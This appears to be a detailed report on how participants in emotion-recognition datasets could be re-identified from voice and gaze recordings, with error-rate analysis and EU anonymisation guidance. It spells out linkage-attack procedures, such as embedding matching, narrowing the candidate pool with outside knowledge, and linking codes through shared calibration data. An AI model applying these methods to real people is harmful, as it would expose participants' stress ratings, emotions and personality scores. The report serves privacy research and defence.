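# Re-identification and emotion inference from emotion-recognition datasets: risks in voice, gaze and physiological recordings, and how access is controlled

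## What the datasets contain and how a recording can be traced to a person

An emotion-recognition dataset contains recordings of people, and each recording is labeled with an emotion. The label may be the emotion the person reported feeling or the one a listener or viewer perceived. Researchers use these datasets to train and test software that estimates emotion from speech, facial expression, eye movements or signals from the body. The datasets normally list people by code instead of name. However, voices, eye movements and heartbeats differ from person to person, so someone who has another recording of the same person may be able to match the two and identify them.

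### People, signals and labels

IEMOCAP, from the University of Southern California, is a standard dataset of emotional speech. Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded seven professional actors and three senior drama students, five women and five men, in five pairs. Each pair spent about six hours in the studio. The actors performed short plays from memory and improvised from brief scenarios, such as an airline offering a passenger $50 for a new bag it has lost, or someone telling a best friend about a university place. Microphones and video cameras recorded both actors, while one actor at a time wore 53 small markers on the face for motion capture. The dataset holds about twelve hours of material, which the team cut into 10,039 speaking turns averaging 4.5 seconds.

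The scenes were meant to elicit particular emotions, but the team labelled each turn using ratings from three students who watched it. One emotion received the most votes in 74.6% of turns, and the remaining quarter have no agreed label. When six of the actors later labelled their own improvised scenes, their choices matched the majority label 60% of the time. The student raters matched it 79% of the time, but that figure is partly inflated because their own votes made up the majority. An IEMOCAP label therefore records what observers perceived, which may differ from what the actor meant to express or actually felt.

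Recordings of actors are also easier to distribute. Busso and colleagues note that copyright and privacy problems had prevented wide sharing of emotional material from television programmes.

Researchers who record body signals more often try to evoke a real emotion. For *egoEMOTION*, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) recorded 43 volunteers, most of them students and all aged 19 to 29. The volunteers wore Meta's Project Aria glasses, which filmed each eye at 90 frames a second, filmed the scene in front of the wearer and logged head movements. Other sensors measured the heart's electrical activity, the pulse, breathing and skin conductance, which changes as a person sweats. Each volunteer watched nine short video clips and then did seven activities, including eating unpleasant jelly beans, playing a horror game and writing a letter to someone they had lost. After every task, they rated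 how pleasant, how intense and how much under control their feeling was, and divided 100% among nine emotions. They had completed a personality questionnaire before the session. The dataset contains over 50 hours of recordings.

Other collections add brain activity, pupil size or speech. The *AFFEC Multimodal Dataset*, released in February 2025, covers 72 people who watched emotional videos while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) and an eye tracker recorded their gaze and pupil diameter. Participants rated the emotion they saw in the video separately from the emotion they felt. *StressID* (Chaptoukaev, Strizhkova and colleagues, 2023) contains heart, skin and breathing signals from 65 people, with voice and video for most of them, recorded during short timed tasks. In one task, participants counted down from 1,011 in sevens, and in another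 they described their own strengths and weaknesses aloud. They then rated their stress from 0 to 10.

These datasets are small by the standards of speech or face research. Of the eleven public datasets that Jammot and colleagues compare, nine have fewer than 60 participants and the largest has 191.

The files in egoEMOTION, AFFEC and StressID are sorted by participant. Developers need this because a fair test of an emotion recogniser uses people who were not in its training data. For example, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), who organise a contest in disguising voices, train their emotion recogniser on eight of the IEMOCAP actors and keep the other two for tuning and testing. The arrangement also helps an attacker, because linking one file to a name links every other file under that participant's code to the same name.

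### Two harms and how they combine

Re-identification means identifying the person in a recording that has no name attached. In a linkage attack, the attacker does this by matching a recording in one dataset to a recording of a known person from elsewhere. Emotion inference means estimating a person's emotional state from a recording, whether or not the person's identity is known.

Re-identification and emotion inference can each occur without the other. An attacker who matches an unlabelled audiobook recording to its reader learns the reader's name but little about their feelings. A company that runs an emotion recogniser on calls from its own customers already knows who they are. Emotion-recognition datasets already contain emotion labels, so an attacker who links a participant's code to a name also learns every label under that code. In egoEMOTION, the attacker would learn how sad the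 person felt while writing to someone they had lost, as well as their score for negative emotionality on the personality test. In StressID, the attacker would learn how much stress the person reported while talking about their own weaknesses. The IEMOCAP actors have less at stake because their labels describe performances.

A mistaken link also does harm, because it attaches one person's stress ratings or personality scores to somebody else's name. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, warned in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) that a wrong link can expose a person to more risk than a correct one.

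### How matching works

The procedure is much the same for voices, eye movements and body signals. In the form that Tomashenko and colleagues use for speech, it runs as follows:

1. The attacker gathers enrolment recordings, which are recordings of people whose names the attacker knows. An online interview or a voice message could serve.
2. A neural network converts each enrolment recording into an embedding, a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it on many other speakers so that recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. If the attacker has several recordings of the same person, the attacker averages their embeddings.
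3. The same network converts the unnamed recording into an embedding.
4. The attacker computes a similarity score for the two embeddings. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them, s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which reaches 1 when both lists point in the same direction.
5. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that both recordings come from one person.

A false match occurs when recordings of two different people score above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two recordings of one person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases missed ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ where the two rates are equal, so EER = P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ). Here P_fa is the share of different-person pairs that the attacker wrongly accepts, and P_miss is the share of same-person pairs that the attacker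 wrongly rejects. An EER of 0% means perfect recognition and 50% is no better than guessing, so a higher EER means better privacy for the people in the recordings.

The share of an attacker's matches that are correct depends on how many different-speaker pairs the attacker tries, so the EER alone does not give it. The main test set of Tomashenko and colleagues contains 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. If the EER were 5%, the attacker would accept about 947 of the same-speaker pairs and about 1,033 of the different-speaker pairs, so more than half of the accepted matches would be wrong.

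### Checking one identity and searching among many

Verification compares a recording with one claimed identity, for example to check whether a speaker is the account holder. In identification, an attacker compares the recording with many candidates and looks for the best match. The usual measure of identification is the Rank-1 identification rate, the share of recordings for which the best match is the right person. Random guessing gives a rate of one divided by the number of candidates, which is 10% for ten people and 0.01% for ten thousand.

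Rank-1 rates from galleries of different sizes are not comparable. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2022) studied the effect with artificial data for up to 100,000 people and photographs from a database of about 13,000 faces. The Rank-1 rate fell linearly with the logarithm of the gallery size, so each tenfold increase in candidates lowered it by roughly the same number of percentage points, while the EER stayed stable. Additional independent measurements of each person could make up for the loss. A Rank-1 rate of 95% among 50 participants in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how well a search through a city would work. An EER from the same laboratory applies better to a larger population, but it does not account for the number of people searched.

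The expected number of wrong matches grows with the size of the gallery. It is the number of strangers in the gallery times the false-match rate, the chance that a given stranger scores above the threshold.

| Strangers in the gallery | Wrong matches at a false-match rate of 1% | Wrong matches at a rate of 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20 |

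At a false-match rate of 1%, a search of 10,000 strangers returns about 100 wrong matches. If the search also returns the right person, the attacker has about 101 names and only one is correct. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, five such searches return about one wrong match in total, so a match is good evidence of identity.

Organisers of large recognition tests limit how often a program may match the wrong person. *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* describes a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute. The verification prize allowed one false match per 1,000 comparisons, and under that limit the winning program still missed 22% of true matches. The identification prize allowed one false alarm per 1,000 searches of a gallery of 691,282 portraits. If errors in different comparisons are independent, a program can meet the search limit only if its false-match rate is no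 higher than about one in 690 million comparisons.

### Why outside knowledge matters

An attacker can avoid these demands by shrinking the gallery. If an attacker using the weak matcher, with its false-match rate of 1%, has reason to believe that the speaker is one of about 50 people, there will be one wrong match for every two searches on average. Provided the right person scores above the threshold each time, about two in three matches will be correct, compared with about one in a hundred when the gallery held 10,000 strangers. This estimate may somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because people of the same age, sex and region can resemble each other more than random strangers do, which would raise the false-match rate within the group.

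Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, propose a way to forecast how identification methods that do well in laboratory tests will perform on larger populations. Some people can be identified without biometric matching. Rocher and colleagues cite the Governor of Massachusetts, whose medical data Latanya Sweeney found in 1997 using his ZIP code, gender and date of birth. If an attacker also has a voice or gaze recording, it is enough for such details to narrow thousands of candidates to dozens rather than to one person.

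The makers of emotion datasets publish many details about their participants. The IEMOCAP paper names the university department where three of the ten speakers were senior students. The egoEMOTION participants were mostly students in their twenties, and a Zurich university ran the study. Chaptoukaev and colleagues recruited mainly by email and word of mouth, and they report that 32% of their participants were master's students and 20% were doctoral students. AFFEC includes a file with each participant's demographic attributes. Other researchers need this information to judge whether a result applies to other groups, but an attacker can use it to list possible participants.

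The search can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose an attacker remembers that a colleague once took part in a stress study, and wants to know what the colleague's recordings reveal. The attacker has a recording of the colleague's voice and compares it with each participant in the dataset. The dataset is now the gallery, and it contains only a few dozen people. For this attack, the attacker must know, or guess correctly, that the colleague is in the dataset. Laboratory experiments usually measure Rank-1 rates with the right person always among the candidates. An attacker who doesn't know whether the colleague is in the dataset must also rule out that the best match is merely the most similar stranger.

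### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Pseudonymisation replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes. The data is pseudonymised, not anonymous, as long as someone could realistically trace a code back to the person, for example with a stored key or by comparing the dataset with other data. European Union data protection law covers pseudonymised data held by anyone who could trace it back to the person, but not anonymous data.

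The Article 29 Working Party, then made up of the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, stated in 2014 that "pseudonymisation is not a method of anonymisation". It cited a study of 1.5 million people's movements in which researchers had replaced identities with labels, yet four location points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Re-identification is more direct with voice or body signals, because an attacker can run the matching procedure on the recording itself, without a key or a list of places.

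Chaptoukaev and colleagues describe the audio and body signals in their StressID dataset as pseudonymised and say they cannot anonymise the video. Participants could keep identifying material out of the public release. Three of the 65 did so, and the team withheld their video but treated their voice and body signals as non-identifying. Because of this classification, once the database exists, the team will stop sharing a participant's video on request but does not delete the audio or body signals. Treating voice as non-identifying is hard to reconcile with the existence of speaker-recognition software.

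The Working Party proposed three tests for anonymity. A dataset is robustly anonymous if none of the following is possible:

- **Singling out**: isolating the records that identify one individual in the dataset.
- **Linkability**: linking at least two records about the same person or the same group of people, within one database or across two.
- **Inference**: deducing, with significant probability, the value of one attribute from the values of others.

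According to the Working Party, pseudonymisation alone leaves all three risks in place, as the datasets described above show. Their files group each participant's records under a separate code, so an attacker can single out one person's records without knowing their name. An attacker who also has enrolment recordings of that person could link them to those records. Jammot and colleagues propose a form of inference as one task for other researchers using their data, namely predicting personality traits from eye-tracking and body signals.

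The 2014 definition of inference is so broad that a strict reading would rule out any useful emotion dataset, since all of them let users deduce something, such as that angry speech tends to be louder. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, has narrowed the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for public comment until 30 October 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft renames the tests No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. It counts only a "specific and meaningful" inference, which must concern one identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and depend on the data rather than on general knowledge. On this reading, if software trained on IEMOCAP estimates a stranger's mood, that does not make IEMOCAP personal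 data about the stranger. But a dataset can fail the test if someone can use a participant's own recordings to deduce something about that participant.

The Board also counts a re-identification technique as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell with enough confidence which result is correct. An average such as the EER does not show whether anyone can be re-identified this way, because one participant with an unusual voice may be easy to recognise even if most are not.

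As a rule of thumb, the Board considers individual records with many detailed measurements the easiest to re-identify, and emotion recordings are of this kind. But it accepts that records of patients' physiological states may pass the No Linkage test if many patients have similar values and the state is likely to vary over time. Stress and excitement vary, often within minutes. The shape of a person's heartbeat or the rhythm of their eye movements may be much more constant, but measuring how constant requires experiments that record the same people on different occasions.

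## Laboratory experiments on recognising people by voice

Some features of an adult's voice, such as those determined by throat length, hardly change from year to year, while others, such as pitch and loudness, can change within a sentence. Speaker-recognition software relies on the stable features, and researchers have measured how well this works in quiet, noisy and emotional recordings.

### What distinguishes one voice from another

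Speech starts with the vocal folds in the larynx, which open and close roughly 100 times a second in many men and 200 times a second in many women. Listeners hear this rate as pitch. The throat, mouth and nose then act as a tube that strengthens some frequencies more than others, through resonances called formants. Speakers shift the formants with their tongue and lips to make different vowels, but a longer tube has lower formants overall, and the tube's dimensions differ from person to person.

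Habits help to identify a speaker too. In *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization*, Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues (2024) point to melody, rhythm and loudness, which reflect a speaker's early learning and social surroundings. Accent gives clues to where someone grew up. The length of individual sounds can also reveal a speaker, according to studies cited by Tomashenko and colleagues. Unlike these features, word choice survives in a written transcript. A reader may recognise a favourite phrase, or the speaker may mention an employer or a home town.

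### From recording to embedding

Many speaker recognisers use ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network design from 2020. It converts an utterance into an embedding in four steps:

1. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the energy in several dozen frequency bands. Three seconds of speech give about 300 frames.
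2. The network's first layers combine each frame with its neighbours and compute new features from them. The version in the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, the voice-disguise contest that Tomashenko and colleagues organise, has 512 features per frame.
3. A pooling layer reduces all the frames to one summary, whose length is the same for short and long recordings. It gives each frame *t* a weight w_t, where the weights add up to 1, and computes the weighted average e = Σ w_t x_t. Here x_t is the list of features for frame *t*. A clear vowel can thus count for more than a pause. ECAPA-TDNN also computes how much each feature varies across the frames.
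4. A final layer compresses the summary into the embedding, which has 192 numbers in a common version.

During training, the network has an extra layer that picks the speaker from a fixed list. The contest organisers trained their network on 364 hours of audiobooks read by 921 people. After training, developers remove the extra layer. The embedding still works for people outside the list, because features that separate hundreds of voices tend to separate other voices too.

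*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, adds WavLM to the recogniser for the next contest. WavLM is a large speech model trained to predict hidden stretches of speech in 94,000 hours of recordings without speaker labels. The 2026 recogniser merges WavLM's features with the frequency-band features inside ECAPA-TDNN, just before the pooling layer.

Models trained to recognise speakers make far fewer errors than models that rely on general speech features. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models in 17 experiments. The seven speaker-trained models had average equal error rates (EERs) between 9.8% and 18.1%. The other five, including three versions of WavLM, averaged between 33% and 42%.

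### Error rates on unaltered speech

In the 2024 contest, the recogniser had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.6% on unaltered speech, the average of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. At those rates, it missed about 48 of the 548 pairs in which both recordings came from the same woman, and about two of the 449 pairs from the same man.

Results on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, do not support Tomashenko and colleagues' conclusion that men are inherently easier to recognise. Kamel and colleagues tested women and men separately on it and found an average EER of 11.0% for women and 11.7% for men. Nine of the twelve models did better on women. The contest's test set contains enrolment recordings from only 16 women and 13 men, so a few unusual voices could affect its result. They are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Cai and colleagues report a similar one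 on the contest's development set, 10.5% for women against 0.9% for men. The cause may be the contest's audiobook recordings or a recogniser trained on them.

The 2026 attacker has an EER of 3.91% on the same test recordings. This does not show that the newer recogniser is better at unaltered speech, because the 2026 test adds pairs of a woman and a man, which are relatively easy to tell apart, and calculates one EER for everyone instead of averaging two. On the development set, the 2026 EER is higher, at 7.34% compared with an average of 5.7% for the two 2024 figures. Miao and colleagues trained their attacker on artificially converted voices so that it could recognise speakers whose voices had been disguised.

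The 2026 plan also gives results of 7.51% for French audiobooks and 4.86% for Spanish ones, compared with 4.75% for a separate English set. It lists 11.39% for German, but its four-language average of 5.54% implies a German figure of about 5%.

All of these are clean recordings of people reading aloud, usually alone and close to a microphone. *Beyond EER* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to ordinary conversation. Its test sets, which NIST prepared from interviews and other recordings, contain 60 to 223 speakers and clips of 10 to 60 seconds. Four recognisers had EERs between 2.6% and 6.5% on most of the sets, including English speech by native speakers of Spanish and Hindi.

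One exception was a set that contained the same 76 people as another set but was sampled at 8 kHz instead of 16 kHz, which removes the higher frequencies. The EERs of two recognisers rose from just under 5% to 22% and 30%, while the other two stayed below 8%. The lower sampling rate cannot fully explain this, because all four did well on other 8 kHz recordings. One of the two recognisers that stayed below 8% had also trained on the collection from which NIST took this set. An attacker who picks an unsuitable recogniser can therefore fail on recordings that another would match easily.

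Background noise and short clips also increase errors. In the Common Voice experiment, the EER rose from about 11% to about 35% with the loudest level of the noise that Kamel and colleagues label crosstalk, meaning other voices. *x-vectors meet emotions* (Pappagari, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites tests on telephone speech in which the EER rose from 2.5% for full recordings to more than 20% when both clips lasted five seconds.

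### Recognising a speaker who is angry or sad

An attacker's enrolment recordings will often be calm, for example an interview or a lecture, while the target recording in an emotion dataset may be angry or tearful. Pappagari and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch in three emotion datasets: IEMOCAP and CREMA-D, which contain acted speech, and MSP-Podcast, which contains clips from podcasts. They compared every clip with every other clip from speakers of the same sex. Kamel and colleagues used RAVDESS, in which 24 actors speak two fixed sentences in different emotions. The table gives the EER for several combinations of emotion in the two recordings.

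| Dataset | Study | Neutral and neutral | Neutral and sad | Neutral and angry | Angry and angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Pappagari and colleagues | 39.4% | 43.3% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| MSP-Podcast | Pappagari and colleagues | 9.0% | 11.9% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| CREMA-D | Pappagari and colleagues | 26.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| RAVDESS | Kamel and colleagues | 8.3% | 20.0% | 23.8% | 19.9% |

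In all four datasets, recognition was worse when one recording was neutral and the other sad or angry than when both were neutral. Anger raised the equal error rate (EER) by 4 to 5.5 percentage points in the 2020 study and by about 15 points on RAVDESS. Fear had the largest effect on RAVDESS, with an EER of 25.6% when neutral recordings were compared with fearful ones.

The RAVDESS figures probably overstate how hard it would be for a well-equipped attacker to recognise speakers. They average all twelve models, including five that were not trained to recognise speakers, and the differences between models are about as large as the effect of emotion. Kamel and colleagues also could not verify the exact lists of pairs or confirm that every result came from the model named beside it.

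It is less clear why emotion interferes. *Improving speaker verification robustness with synthetic emotional utterances* (2024) attributes the problem to the mismatch between an angry voice and calm enrolment speech. CREMA-D fits this explanation, because two angry clips were easier to match than two neutral ones. On RAVDESS, however, most of the increase in errors was present even when both recordings were angry, and on MSP-Podcast the mismatch made no difference. The paper's remedy, which an attacker could also use, is to convert neutral training speech into artificial angry and happy speech in the same person's voice and train the recogniser on both.

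The IEMOCAP error rates of around 40% are not far from chance, which is 50%. Pappagari and colleagues attribute them to very short clips, most of them under four seconds, and to a recogniser trained on a different kind of speech. But IEMOCAP has on average more than an hour of speech per actor, and an attacker who knows which clips belong together can average their embeddings. The attacker can also use the emotion labels to pick out the neutral clips and compare only those with calm enrolment speech. Neither team tested such an attack, but it would probably do much better than the clip-by-clip figures suggest.

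### Identity in emotion embeddings

Cai and colleagues tested whether the embeddings that emotion recognisers produce, which are lists of numbers computed from a recording, also identify the speaker. They trained a speaker-verification system on these embeddings alone and describe the result as "semi-effective". Some developers share embeddings instead of recordings because they assume that embeddings made for one purpose are of little use for another. Given this result, replacing a dataset's audio with emotion embeddings would not reliably hide who spoke.

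Conversely, networks trained to recognise speakers also capture some information about emotion. Pappagari and colleagues added a simple classifier to one such network to sort its embeddings by emotion. On IEMOCAP this scored 59 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 40 for a similar network trained from scratch on emotional speech. The people in the test were not in the training data, so the classifier had not just learned which actor tended to sound angry. *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* (2025) likewise reports some emotion information in two kinds of speaker embedding. This may be partly because pitch and loudness are useful for recognising both speakers and emotions.

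Audio embeddings that were not designed to recognise speakers or emotions can still reveal who is speaking. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested four general audio models that developers use to detect sounds such as alarms or coughing. An attacker received the embedding of one two-second clip from each of five speakers and had to match further clips to the right person. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 72%, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing. The experiment used only five speakers and 100 clips, so it gives little idea of how often identification would succeed in a larger group.

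### Matching profiles instead of voices

An attacker can also use a voice to estimate attributes of the speaker, then look for somebody who matches them. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, tested this on 72 celebrities from VoxCeleb2, a collection of speech from YouTube. They trained four classifiers on ECAPA-TDNN embeddings to infer gender (two categories), age group (three), accent (29) and profession (six).

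The attacker infers each target's profile from a single utterance and each known speaker's profile from an average of about 340 utterances. The attacker then looks for a known speaker whose profile matches the target's on all four attributes, and picks at random if several do. If every profile were identical, the attacker would be wrong 98.6% of the time (1 − 1/72). The measured error rate was 67%, so the attacker correctly identified about one target in three.

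From one utterance, the classifiers got gender right 99% of the time, age group 76%, accent 64% and profession 53%. Despite these errors, the attack worked slightly better with inferred profiles of the known speakers than with their true ones, which gave an error rate of 72%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. If the accent classifier consistently takes a Canadian speaker for an Irish one, the mistake appears in both inferred profiles, so they still match, but the target's inferred profile no longer matches the true one. A mistake can even make someone easier to find if few others in the group have the wrong value.

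The result for true profiles has a higher error rate but matters more for emotion datasets, because this version of the attack needs no enrolment recording. Rahman and colleagues instead compiled the true attributes from public sources such as Wikipedia. Among the 72 celebrities, 39% had a unique combination of the four attributes. The share would be smaller in a group of thousands, but many emotion datasets have fewer than 72 participants. However, students of similar ages would be harder to tell apart than celebrities from many countries and professions.

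The team also tried the attack on speech altered by four voice anonymisers, using classifiers trained only on unaltered speech. The error rate was between 71% and 82% with inferred profiles of the known speakers. With true profiles it was between 58% and 76%, but two of these results are hard to reconcile with the method. The attacker must infer all four attributes correctly to find the right person's true profile. For one anonymiser, the classifiers got the profession right only 26% of the time, so the attacker should have succeeded at most 26% of the time, but the error rate of 62% implies a success rate of 38%. The calculation may leave out targets whose profile matched nobody. If so, the figures for unaltered speech would also overstate the attacker's success.

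### Datasets made from public recordings

Laboratory experiments give the attacker enrolment recordings, which are voice samples from known speakers. For datasets cut from podcasts or broadcasts, such recordings are already online, often with the speaker's name. Podcast hosts usually introduce their guests by name, and the same people may appear in other episodes. MSP-Podcast excludes segments with background music, telephone-quality sound or overlapping voices, which also makes the remaining clips well suited to speaker recognition. The release that Pappagari and colleagues used has 690 speakers.

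An attacker may not need voice matching to identify the speaker in these clips. If a clip contains a distinctive sentence, searching podcast transcripts for it can lead to the original episode and the guest's name. Actors in datasets such as IEMOCAP and RAVDESS are more exposed than most volunteers because some of their other performances may be online under their names.

An attacker could use VoxCeleb2, which has labelled speech from about 6,100 celebrities, as a set of known voices. If the attacker compared one neutral MSP-Podcast clip with all 6,100, using a recogniser with the 9% error rate from 2020, about 550 people would match wrongly. If the attacker knew which podcast the clip came from and had a list of ten possible guests, the expected number of wrong matches would fall to about one. A better recogniser or several clips from the same speaker would reduce both numbers.

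The largest of the NIST test sets has 223 speakers and the audiobook test has 40, so none of the experiments tested whether a voice can be found among millions of people.

The experiments also start with an attacker who wants to make the match, so their error rates don't measure how many people would try. An attacker who identifies the speaker in a podcast clip learns how listeners rated speech that anyone could already hear. A colleague or employer might have more reason to look for someone in a stress study such as StressID.

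## Laboratory experiments on recognising people by gaze

Recordings of named people's eye movements are harder to find online than samples of their voices, so the most likely attackers are organisations that already track people's eyes, such as makers of virtual-reality (VR) headsets, developers of headset apps and university laboratories. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of motion data from headsets. Of the 62 that describe attacks, 28 use eye movements. They also warn that it may be impossible to find out who used a public dataset for an attack.

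### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers film the eye with a small infrared camera, and software estimates the horizontal and vertical angles of gaze about 30 to 1,000 times a second. The eye is nearly still for most of the recording, in pauses called fixations that typically last a few tenths of a second. Between fixations it jumps to the next point in a movement called a saccade, which takes a few hundredths of a second. The eyes can also follow a moving object smoothly. Many trackers also record blinks and pupil diameter.

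People differ in how fast their saccades are, how often those saccades overshoot the target and how long their eyes pause in between. These patterns depend on the eye muscles and the parts of the brain that control them, and much of that control is involuntary. If the tracker films both eyes, the recording also shows how they work together, such as how far they turn inwards to look at something close.

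The shape of the eye also matters. A tracker can estimate the optical axis, a line through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil, without help from the person. But people see most sharply with the fovea, a small area of the retina that lies slightly off this line. The visual axis, which runs from the fovea to the object the person is looking at, therefore differs from the optical axis by a few degrees, and the angle varies from person to person. To estimate this angle, the tracker needs a calibration, in which the person looks at dots in known positions and the software computes a correction.

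None of the experiments below measures how well pupil diameter alone identifies a person, so they give no estimate of the risk from the pupil recordings in a dataset such as AFFEC.

### From eye movements to an embedding

Several of the experiments use the same neural network, which Lohr and Komogortsev (2022), in *Eye Know You Too*, designed at Texas State University. It converts five seconds of eye movement into an embedding of 128 numbers:

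1. Software converts the gaze angles into horizontal and vertical velocities, by fitting a smooth curve to seven consecutive samples at a time. This discards the exact position of the gaze and keeps its movement.
2. The software caps velocities at 1,000 degrees per second, rescales them and replaces missing values with zero.
3. Eight layers search the sequence for patterns. Each layer computes 32 features from the output of all the layers before it, and each covers a longer stretch of the recording than the last. The eighth covers 257 samples.
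4. The network averages each feature over the five seconds, and a final layer converts the averages into the embedding.

For longer recordings, the attacker averages the embeddings of several five-second windows.

For each window *i*, training mainly reduces the quantity

L_i = (1/α) log(1 + Σ_same exp(−α(S_ik − λ))) + (1/β) log(1 + Σ_other exp(β(S_ik − λ)))

Here S_ik is the cosine similarity between windows *i* and *k*, α = 2, β = 50 and λ = 0.5. The first sum runs over windows from the same person and the second over windows from other people. The first term shrinks as windows from the same person become more similar. A window from another person adds almost nothing to the second term while its similarity is below 0.5, but adds steadily more as its similarity rises above that.

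### The GazePro experiment

The largest test of this network is by Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*. It used GazePro, an internal Meta dataset of recordings from 9,202 people aged 13 to 88. They followed dots for about 20 minutes while wearing a VR headset that measured their gaze 72 times a second, with about the same quality as Meta's Quest Pro. The team trained the network on 6,747 people and tested it on the other 2,455.

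Most tests compared two 20-second samples of eye movements following a jumping dot. This gave 2,359 same-person pairs and about 5.7 million different-person pairs. The table gives the EER and the share of same-person pairs the network missed when the threshold allowed one false match in 50,000.

| Gaze data the network receives | EER | True matches missed at 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual axis, left eye | 8.53% | 99.2% |
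| Visual axis, both eyes | 3.73% | 93.1% |
| Optical axis, both eyes | 7.93% | 98.5% |
| Difference between the axes, both eyes | 0.27% | 45.6% |
| Both axes, both eyes | 0.08% | 17.7% |
| Both axes, both eyes, best training | 0.04% | 2.4% |

The best version combined four networks trained for ten times as long. At the strict threshold, it missed about 57 of the 2,359 true matches (2.4%) and accepted about 114 false ones out of 5.7 million. This miss rate is within the 3% that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, allows at this threshold. With five seconds of gaze instead of 20, it missed 33% of true matches.

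Few attackers could train on thousands of people. When Lohr and colleagues used the visual axes of both eyes, the EER was 19.2% with 250 people in the training set, 6.2% with 1,000 and 4.1% with 6,000. The EER for an attacker who trains on public data would be closer to 19.2%, unless a company with a large collection publishes its trained network.

### Identity in calibration data

The biggest improvement in the table came from giving the network both axes. The difference between them, which exists in the data only because of the calibration, gave an EER of 0.27% by itself. Recordings of the visual axes, which contain the actual eye movements, gave 3.73%. The network receives velocities, so a constant offset between the axes would cancel out, and the network must be using changes in the offset as the eye turns.

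This result probably overstates how well an attacker could recognise someone from a new recording. Each person in GazePro calibrated the headset once, and the team applied the same correction to both recordings in a pair. The network could therefore match the correction itself, including any error the tracker made that day. Without the optical axis, the longer training only brought the EER down to 2.99%, and the network missed 77% of true matches at the strict threshold.

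A later study, *Gaze Authentication* (Lohr, Proulx and colleagues, 2025), used data from 8,849 GazePro participants who had each calibrated twice, once with dots two metres away and once at 75 centimetres. Recognition worked better when both recordings used the same calibration distance. However, the same-distance condition reused one calibration for both recordings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of recalibrating. The study also found that better tracking improves recognition, which suggests that newer devices will make people easier to identify.

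Anyone who publishes gaze data should treat the calibration as identifying. A dataset reveals the calibration if it includes its parameters, or both uncorrected and corrected gaze. The risk is greatest when two files share one calibration. For example, if a laboratory splits a session between two datasets and gives the participant a different code in each, the shared calibration could link the codes. Publishing only the corrected gaze avoids this, though the eye movements could still identify the participant.

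### The estimated limit of 148,000 people

The GazePro team also tested how recognition depends on the number of candidates. They trained on 4,000 people and drew random galleries of up to 5,000 candidates from the rest. The equal error rate (EER) stayed between 0.41% and 0.45%, while the Rank-1 identification rate fell as the gallery grew. The team fitted a curve of the form a√N + b to the Rank-1 rates, where N is the gallery size. They extrapolated the curve to zero, which it reached at about 148,000 people, and gave this as a rough estimate of the gallery size at which identification would be no better than chance.

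The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line reaches zero at 32,000 people, or at 42,000 if fitted only to the last four points. A curve based on the logarithm of the gallery size, the pattern that Friedman and colleagues found in artificial data, reaches zero at 200 billion, about 25 times the world's population. The square-root curve fitted the measurements best, but those measurements all come from galleries no larger than one-thirtieth of the estimated limit.

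The study's own error rates also contradict the estimate. At a threshold that gives a false-match rate of 1 in 50,000, the network in this test still accepted about 29% of true matches. If errors for different strangers are independent, there is about a 5% chance that none of 148,000 strangers scores above that threshold. The right person would then come first in at least 1.5% of searches (0.29 × 0.05). That is more than 2,000 times the rate for guessing, although identification by gaze would still be unreliable in such a large group.

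*Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) cites the figure with the opposite meaning, saying that the GazePro study "theorizes that users can be uniquely identified" among nearly 150,000 others. Komogortsev also co-wrote the GazePro study. The figure does not support either reading well, and it matters little for emotion datasets, which are far smaller.

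### Public datasets and recordings made years apart

Outsiders cannot download GazePro, but they can use smaller public collections. GazeBase contains recordings of 322 college-aged people, made with a laboratory tracker that measured the left eye 1,000 times a second. Participants read, watched videos, followed dots and played a game. Some returned for up to nine rounds over 37 months, and each round had two sessions about half an hour apart.

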